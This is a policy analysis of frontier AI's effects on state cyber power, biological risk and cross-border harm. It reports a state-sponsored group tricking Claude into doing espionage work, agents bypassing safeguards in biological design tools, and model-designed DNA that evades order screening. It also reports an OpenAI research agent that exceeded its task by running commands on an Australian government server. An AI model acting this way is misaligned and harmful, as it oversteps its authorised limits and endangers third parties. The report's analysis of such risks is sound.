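A state can use the best AI models even if they were built in a rival country. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked Claude into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign without human guidance. Google has caught state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran and North Korea misusing its Gemini assistant. The hackers were using American models, but through accounts that the companies could monitor and close.

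The American government may be able to get the same models with their safeguards switched off, as AISI does for its tests. It could use them in offensive cyber operations. Csernatoni and Pawlak read its March 2026 cyber strategy as treating such operations, including AI-enabled ones, as a more routine tool of policy.

### Dependence on foreign models

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe relies so heavily on American models, cloud services and intelligence that it would have little freedom to act alone in a crisis. They don't think Europe can match American or Chinese offensive abilities, and instead recommend "asymmetric resilience", which means investing in AI-driven defence, spare capacity and quick recovery so that an attacker gains little by disrupting European systems.

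CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, a commentary from a transatlantic think tank, puts more of the responsibility on Europe. Companies can cite the risk of EU regulation as a reason to withhold a model, and Washington can cite national security. Britain is in a better position because it built an institute that can test sensitive models securely and agreed in 2024 to cooperate with the United States on such tests. If this explanation is right, the EU could gain more access by building a similar institute. It would still depend on American goodwill, as Britain does, since the June order applied to all foreign nationals.

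Europeans disagree about the remedy. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own* calls for a European frontier model, on which small firms would build security tools. The alliance represents such firms, which could benefit from this proposal. Grimm wants European security agencies to adopt American models, because he thinks that relying on weaker ones will soon be like staffing a government with mediocre interns. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, takes a middle position. He would move a lot of large-scale, repetitive work to "good enough" models that Europeans control, which would give other countries less leverage, though he concedes that this is not sufficient.

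A somewhat older model may be adequate for some tasks, such as reading server logs after a break-in, but not for others, such as finding security flaws before an adversary with a frontier model does.

Hugging Face chose a less restricted Chinese model to defend itself against an American company's agents, The Indian Express reported. It was held back by safeguards meant to hinder attackers, rather than by weak models, and turned to a Chinese supplier as a result. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this is not only a European problem. Clément Delangue, who told the Security Council about the choice, has a commercial interest in the story because his company hosts openly shared models. His account also doesn't show how well the defence would have gone with an American tool.

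### How far behind open-weight models are

If open-weight models quickly match closed ones, dependence on other countries for AI matters less, because any state can download a good model and no foreign government can withdraw it. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag by finding how much earlier the best closed models reached the level of a new open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed cyber figures. AISI tested two Chinese models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a second estimate, based on a cyber index built by the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an older range for the lag in general ability, based on outside data.

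| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (AISI) | Leading models over time | 4 to 8 months |

On cyber tasks, the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of models from most of 2025. But each month of lag represents a larger difference in ability when the frontier is moving faster. At the eight-month doubling time for task length that AISI estimated in November 2025, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best new open-weight models could. At the revised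 doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. These conversions are rough because AISI measured the lag and the doubling times in different ways, but they suggest that the gap in ability had not narrowed even though the lag had.

The longer simulated attacks are probably more relevant to states than the short tasks, but the evidence from them is weaker. On "The Last Ones", which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

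The open-weight models are cheaper to run. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A poor state could therefore buy about seventy DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. That would help it try many weak targets, but would not help much against a target that the model cannot break into.

Later results are mixed. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on a test using 41 flaws in the part of Google's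 Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and that Kimi K3 scored far lower but beat GLM-5.2. Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that permits modification and redistribution, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running many copies takes a lot of hardware, which most governments can obtain more easily than most criminals.

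The best closed models have also improved. AISI warned in July that its lag figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Two OpenAI models have since solved Zero Energy, so the July figures may already understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

None of these measures compares states directly. They use public release dates, but a government may get a model before its release or use one that no company releases. China's agencies, for example, may have better models than Chinese companies publish. Two states with the same model would still have unequal cyber power if one had enough chips to run a thousand agents and the other only ten.

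### How a crisis could become harder to manage

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition over AI could lead to war if states misjudge the balance of power or fear being overtaken. They discuss a race to build AI far more capable than humans, not just cyber operations. Their argument about misjudgment applies fairly well to existing cyber tools, while the one about being overtaken mostly depends on systems that don't exist yet.

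States can count planes and missiles, but they can't count AI ability, and tests of it are imprecise. So two governments may reach very different conclusions about which is stronger. Hidden intrusions make this worse, because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival is already inside its networks. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war, which explains why such mistakes matter.

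Suppose two states dispute a territory that they could divide. State A believes that it would win a war with probability p, and state B believes that A would win with probability q. War would cost them c and d respectively, measured as shares of the territory's value. A will prefer war to any share below p − c, and B will prefer war to giving A more than q + d. They can therefore find a peaceful division only if

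p − q ≤ c + d

Suppose states A and B are bargaining over how to divide a territory, and fighting would lose each of them the equivalent of 8 percent of its value. If both put A's chance of winning a war at 50 percent, any division that gives A between 42 and 58 percent is better for both than war. Now suppose A secretly gets into B's air-defence network and raises its estimate to 70 percent, while B's estimate stays at 50. A now wants at least 62 percent and B will concede at most 58, so no division satisfies both. A could correct B's mistake by revealing the intrusion, but B would then remove it and A would lose its advantage.

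There is some evidence that informed observers misjudge AI's cyber ability. The Zero Energy result surprised even AISI, which works with the companies and tests their models. A foreign intelligence service judging those models from outside will probably make larger errors. But uncertainty doesn't always lead to war, because a government that isn't sure its cyber weapons will work, or that suspects its own networks are compromised, may be more cautious.

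Faster operations leave less time to notice such mistakes. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed compressed months of skilled work into days. If governments respond by automating their counterattacks, they may retaliate before anyone has considered the political consequences. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* warns of this danger and adds that attackers can deceive the automated systems. Automatically disconnecting an infected server carries little of this risk compared with automatically attacking whoever is thought to control it.

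Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect attribution to become harder as thousands of agents act for one operator, machines generate false clues and governments work through contractors. Sometimes no government will have ordered the intrusion. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a government website in Australia, an American ally. A similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry during a dispute over Taiwan could look like preparation for war.

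Closed models may sometimes make cyberattacks easier to attribute. Anthropic identified a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, presumably with help from its records of how the group used Claude. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no such records with the developer.

The gravest danger concerns nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. A government that fears an adversary has broken into them may decide to launch early or hand part of the decision to a machine, even if the systems are secure. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. AISI's tests used simulated company networks, so they are poor evidence about whether current models could break into nuclear command systems.

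War could also start if a state expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage and attacks while it still can. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk an attack if it saw a rival's systems improving themselves very rapidly.

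They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an example of such talk, urges the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch". Booz Allen is a US government contractor and would probably profit if Washington agreed, but a Chinese planner might still take the phrase as a statement of American intentions.

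### Whether a lead would last

Sceptics reply that no country could keep a decisive lead for long. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others, such as the policy researcher Helen Toner, expect espionage to erode any advantage, as did Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves in an earlier paper. The lag figures suggest a third reason, which is that other countries can soon download models close to those the leader had.

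These replies are fairly convincing against the idea that one country will permanently dominate cyberspace, but less so against the idea that a short lead is dangerous. In four to seven months, a state can get into many foreign networks and hide there. It doesn't lose that access when its rivals obtain an equally good model, because they still have to find the intruder. Stealing a model is also of limited use to a state without enough chips to run it.

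A temporary lead may increase the pressure to act. If leaders expect a lead to last only months, they have less reason to fear a rival's but more reason to use their own while they have it. Which motive is stronger probably depends on the crisis, and no historical case settles the question. The sceptics' argument would be more reassuring if defenders could regularly search for and remove intruders, because access gained during a lead would then be temporary too.

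### When the two goals conflict

Wide access to models helps weaker states defend themselves and makes them less dependent on foreign suppliers. An open-weight release, for example, frees a European ministry from an American export order. But it also gives attackers the same models, which helps criminal groups attack targets such as European hospitals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits, and noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

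Some supporters of open models have begun to take the models' cyber risks more seriously. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks began to materialise in October, when a wave of critical software flaws became public. He also thought the heavy load on security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, because more people were now trying to repair the internet's software.

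If one country's companies and agencies keep the strongest models to themselves, fewer criminals get them, but that country's lead grows and other governments have more reason to fear it. Someone concerned mainly about ransomware may therefore support a restriction that someone worried about American dominance opposes, even if they agree on the facts.

Giving defenders in many countries early access to a model reduces the conflict between the two goals, especially among allies. It works less well between rivals, because a model that helps a Chinese utility find its own flaws would also help Chinese intelligence find American ones. A company could instead keep the model, search the utility's software itself, and send back only the flaws it finds. But the utility would have to let a foreign company examine its code, and trust that the company's government would not see the results first.

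## How frontier AI affects biological risk

Biological attacks are so rare that the evidence about AI's effect on them comes from laboratory trials, written tests and expert judgement. This evidence is mixed. Models from 2026 seem to help trained biologists plan difficult work much faster. It is still unknown how much they help a novice make a weapon, because the one large laboratory trial with novices used models from mid-2025.

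### Three pathways and three factors

Annual expected harm is the product of three factors:

H = N × p × D

The expected harm from biological attacks in a year is N × p × D, where N is the average number of attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average harm from a successful attempt. With invented numbers, one attempt every five years (N = 0.2), a 1 percent chance of success and a million deaths per success give an expected 2,000 deaths a year. Doubling one factor doubles that figure, and doubling all three raises it to 16,000.

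AI could change these factors in three ways. It could give novices basic competence, and it could help skilled groups or states work faster. AI agents could also operate biological design tools, which are specialised AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences.

| Pathway | Attempts (N) | Chance of success (p) | Harm per success (D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices gain basic competence | Rises if more people think they can do it | Rises from a very low level | Changes little |
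| Skilled groups or states gain speed | Rises if each attempt takes less time | Rises | Rises if they use the time to design something worse |
| Agents operate design tools | Rises if a group no longer needs a specialist | Rises | Could rise the most |

The factors differ so much between groups that it makes sense to calculate H for each group and add the results. A great many novices could attempt an attack, but each would have a tiny chance of success. A state programme would have a much better chance, but few governments would try, because they would endanger their own people and the Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons. AI that made novices five times as likely to succeed would raise total risk almost fivefold only if novices already accounted for almost all of it.

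### The laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the first pathway. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without protocols or human help. The tasks simulated building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

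The trial's main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759). There was therefore no sign in the trial that AI helped novices finish the sequence.

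The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI did seem to help people get further. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 stages of the work that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through.

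The exception was the last stage of assembling DNA, where the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with AI requested their materials sooner than those without it but chose the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading. Participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks.

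After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks (the core three, plus handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA) in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight because the researchers chose it only after seeing how few people had finished.

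Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately rather than as one project. Other features may have made AI seem less capable than it is. Participants worked only four hours a day, had four hours of training in using AI, and in 40 percent of cases never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

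### How uncertainty compounds over several steps

Making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If AI multiplied the chance of success at every step by the same factor, it would multiply the chance of completing the whole project by that factor raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Equal steps | Low end (0.74 per step) | Central estimate (1.4 per step) | High end (2.62 per step) |
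| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 123 |

A modest multiplier of 1.4 on the chance of success at each step compounds to 5.4 over five steps. The range also widens so much that it is consistent with almost any opinion about AI and biological weapons, from AI cutting the chance of success by four-fifths to AI multiplying it by 123.

These figures illustrate how uncertainty grows. They do not estimate the uplift for a real weapon, because they assume that AI helps equally at every step and that success at one step is independent of success at the next. Neither assumption is realistic. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, so AI could not make success at that task 2.62 times as likely, because the success rate would then exceed 100 percent. People who are good at one step also tend to be good at the next. Multiplying an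 uplift of 1.4 across the trial's three core tasks gives 2.7, but the researchers' model gives an uplift of only 1.32 for completing all three, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The extremes of the range also require the true uplift to be at the same end of its interval at every step. If the errors at different steps were unrelated, high ones would partly cancel low ones, and the five-step range would shrink to roughly 1.3 to 22.

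A novice's chance of completing a weapon could still be small after a 123-fold uplift. If the unaided chance were one in a million, the uplift would raise it to about one in 8,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how many deaths a success would cause, which the trial did not measure.

### Written tests and comparisons with experts

Models do far better on written tests than the trial would suggest. The Virology Capabilities Test asks multiple-choice questions about practical virology, many of them with images. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex did worse than experts on ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, scoring 43.8 percent against their 54 percent.

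These tests measure what a model knows and can work out when an expert asks a clear question. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because they scored well on such tests, yet novices who used the models finished no more often than those who didn't. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. A high score is therefore better evidence about the second pathway, where the user is trained, than about the first.

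A 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or weak in their methods. Developers have since compared models with skilled people more directly. For one Anthropic test, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied RNA sequences with measured scores. The task was to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people with strong skills in both biology and machine learning. Mythos 5.1 beat three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. Because the sequences were unpublished, the model can't have memorised the answers.

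A design that scores well on one measured property is still far from a working organism, and Anthropic calls the test an early indicator that is necessary but not sufficient. The test may also understate what the model can do. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost.

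A defensive exercise gives the best evidence that AI speeds up skilled people. Anthropic paired six biologists with doctorates with experts in using AI. It gave each pair 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders estimated that such plans would take an average of 72.5 eight-hour working days without AI, about 36 times as long. Two of the three pairs whose biologist did not specialise in plant disease outperformed all three specialist pairs.

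The 36-fold figure is uncertain because no team did the task without AI, and the 72.5 days are the graders' guess at how long that would take. In a similar Anthropic exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell who had written which plans. With five or six teams, either result could be chance. The exercises also ended with written plans, so they left out growing things and waiting to see whether they work, which takes much of the time in biology.

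Anthropic also tested the danger more directly by having five teams of three use Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in obtaining and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps when examined closely.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Developers combine such results into a judgement about how dangerous a model is. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new types of weapon. A well-funded team could then use the model in place of a world-leading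 specialist.

In 2026 Anthropic treated a series of models as having CB-1 abilities, including Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its safety summary of 2 October. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and it applies the protections as a precaution. That is sensible when a mistake could do so much harm. But these decisions don't prove that AI now lets science graduates make biological weapons, and they are weaker evidence for restrictions than a measurement would be. The people CB-1 describes are much like the novices in the Hong trial, and no comparable trial has tested such people with these newer models.

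The CB-2 threshold was harder to judge. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could already replace a world-class expert in a few areas. In September the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None rated it 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

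A model that can't replace an expert falls short of CB-2, but it can still raise expected harm through the second pathway by making an existing team faster or more likely to succeed. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-funded expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It judged the resulting catastrophic risk to be low but higher than for any of its previous models. It also thought a sophisticated state making a determined effort would have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

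Like OpenAI with its cyber scale, Anthropic sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic reworded CB-2 before these decisions. An earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet, so a finding that a model has not crossed it may be less reassuring than it would have been under the old wording.

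The outside review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticizes the verdict for relying on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and one of them gave it zero. The review also objects that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although outside groups had tested it for other risks.

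### Agents that operate biological design tools

Using a biological design tool usually takes training in both biology and programming. Someone has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, interpret the output and often pass it on to another tool. An AI agent could do much of this work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes two dangers. Agents could make the tools usable by people who can't operate them themselves, and they could help experts design something more harmful than they otherwise could. In the formula, the first increases N and p, and the second increases D.

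There is some evidence for the first danger. The Forum cites tests by the research organisation RAND in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool aren't enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. Agents may also be able to rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software.

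Evidence for the second is thinner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a small experiment in which the company asked models to run a protein-design project from start to finish. They had 24 hours and $10,000 to produce 30 designs for proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5, which scores about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, failed in both its attempts. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, after giving up on part of the goal, and nothing in the other.

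Three attempts are too few to rank the models, but Opus 5's scores on short tasks did not predict whether it would finish a long one. Mythos 5's success shows that an agent can manage a design project lasting a full day. This is relevant to biological risk because developing a weapon is also a long project, though the experiment involved neither a whole organism nor an attempt to cause harm.

Someone still has to physically make the design and test whether it works. The Forum expects this to become easier as more laboratories accept orders online and automate their experiments. For now, this pathway could raise D more than the others could, but it has the least evidence behind it.

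### What forecasters expect

Since no experiment can measure the yearly chance of an epidemic, some researchers have surveyed experts and skilled forecasters instead. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

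The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. If AI companies kept their models closed and well protected against misuse, and governments required synthetic DNA suppliers to screen their orders, the median forecast fell back to about 0.4 percent.

In a second survey, after the Hong trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would finish without AI and 27 percent with it, so most people overestimated both the novices and the models. Virologists did worst, predicting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work is for a novice.

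The same people put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. Their definition included accidental outbreaks, as well as outbreaks that cost $1 trillion but killed fewer than 100,000 people. After learning the trial's results, the 65 who answered again lowered their median to 0.2 percent. When they imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median rose to 0.7 percent. They expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to roughly double the total risk. That is reasonable, because laboratory accidents and state programmes contribute to the total regardless of novices' skill.

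The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Models now score far above the average expert on a virology test, so a reader of the first survey might think the risk had already risen most of the way to 1.5 percent. The second group, who had seen how little the models helped novices in a laboratory, thought it was 0.2 percent. Part of the difference arises because the surveys asked different people different questions, and the average expert is easier to beat than a top team. But the difference also suggests that the first group relied too much on written tests.

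None of these figures is precise. In the second survey, a quarter of the initial answers were 0.005 percent or lower and a quarter were 1 percent or higher, a 200-fold spread. The surveys show which evidence experts find alarming and which safeguards they think would help, but a government can't use them to work out how many lives a restriction would save.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, favours this screening because it comes at the point where a design on a computer becomes a physical thing. Screening lowers p for anyone who has to order DNA, whichever model they used, if any, so it still works against someone with an open-weight model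 that no company can monitor.

Screening of DNA orders can fail if a design looks different from anything on the list, or if the buyer finds a company that doesn't check. Anthropic has tested whether its models can design DNA fragments that pass screening and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in practice. Screening is improving. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded software caught some of the dangerous sequences that had been rewritten by AI or split into pieces. In June 2026, campaigners were still calling for mandatory screening in an open letter, so the protection that experts assumed in the 2025 survey was not yet fully in place.

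### The remaining barriers and AI's help to defenders

Sceptics point to three barriers that information alone doesn't remove. Attackers need tacit skill, which people pick up by doing a task or watching someone else do it. They also have to obtain materials and equipment, and then test whether what they have made works. The Hong trial is good evidence that skill matters, because only about one novice in seventeen finished the core sequence even with the laboratory and materials supplied. James Lewis's claim that biological weapons are easy to make therefore looks too strong, at least for novices working alone.

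The trial also shows that experts can be wrong about which skills are hard. Many had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half managed it without AI. The Federation's experts warned against treating a convincing answer as proof of real-world ability, and against assuming that today's barriers will last. The need for materials and testing probably restrains a novice more than a state, which already has laboratories and can hide a weapons programme inside legitimate research.

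AI also helps people defend against disease. Software that detects an outbreak sooner lowers D. If cases double every five days, an alarm that comes 15 days earlier lets doctors respond when there are only one-eighth as many cases. The US Department of Defense has announced a programme to use AI to monitor for biological threats. But a detector helps only if people trust it. BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological weapons released in cities, lost trust because naturally occurring microbes kept triggering it.

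Many of the abilities that worry biosecurity experts are dual-use. Dyno develops gene therapies, and Anthropic's crop exercise was a defensive project. A model that predicts how a change to a protein will affect it can help someone design a vaccine or a drug. Keeping such a model from everyone would lower p for attackers but also give up some reduction in D. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between a general chatbot and a tool built for altering viruses.

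### What nobody has tested on 2026 models

The evidence that AI makes biological risk worse is strongest for trained people. By 2026 the best models outscored most virologists on written virology tests, and skilled reviewers found that the models saved time. Such models would very likely give a capable group with bad intentions at least some help. But no public study has measured how much AI would speed up such a group's laboratory work, and the most direct test would be too dangerous to run.

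The trial with mid-2025 models did not find that AI helped novices complete the work, and there is no equivalent result for 2026 models. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of about 7 percent with AI, rising to 11 percent by 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since AI has often passed written tests sooner than forecasters expected.

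Repeating the trial at the same size probably wouldn't settle whether AI helps novices. If 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and 10 percent with it, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and the models would be out of date by the time anyone had recruited the participants, run the experiment and published the results. One of the Federation's experts pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 came from 2024 and used models built in 2022. Governments will probably have to decide on restrictions without knowing how much the newest models help novices.

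## Why national measures may not contain the effects

A country can regulate its own AI companies strictly and still suffer harm from a model built, released or misused abroad. The harm can arrive through infectious disease, software that many countries share, remote access to models, or copies of open-weight models. A government has some control over each route, but much more over some than others.

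### Four routes across borders

A traveller can carry a new virus abroad before any doctor has noticed the disease. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, so other countries could not prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. The international health rules of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China was not breaking them. Governments have since improved the rules.

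A country acting alone can test travellers, stockpile masks and drugs, and look for unusual infections in its own hospitals. These measures can save many lives, but they often begin only after the outbreak has grown elsewhere. Self-spreading malware such as NotPetya also crosses borders, although disconnecting a computer network is easier than isolating a population.

Shared software exposes many countries to the same flaw at once. In October 2026 several Australian government websites went offline for urgent patching after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia could not control when the flaws were found, but it could take its sites down and repair them without anyone's permission. A government can also look for flaws in the software its agencies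 depend on, or pay people to maintain it. Shared software helps repairs spread too, since a patch that one team publishes is usually available everywhere.

Remote access lets someone in one country use a model that runs on computers in another. Good Ancestors (2025), an Australian policy organisation, summarised several cases that Anthropic had disclosed, including a fraudulent employment scheme run from North Korea and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The country where the AI company operates has the most control over such misuse. It can require the company to check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, which protects people everywhere. The victim's country can only ask the company or the company's government for help, prosecute anyone it can reach, and make its own networks harder to attack.

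After a developer publishes a model's weights, even its own government has little control over them. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the biological risks from open-weight models threaten all states, and he wants the United States and China to agree on common norms. But the United States could begin both of his proposals by itself. He proposes having US intelligence agencies watch online forums for signs that people are building harmful biological models, and setting standards for screening the dangerous agents that private laboratories develop. A country can also forbid its own developers to publish certain weights, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing similar ones.

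### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI test caused an unintended security breach in Australia. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government later gave to parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

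News of the intrusion took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after searching billions of old agent runs. The company then took 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. Agency staff saw the email after about a day and a half, took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and rated the incident "low" in impact.

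Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before warning those affected, but should have warned them much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might not have discovered it without the email.

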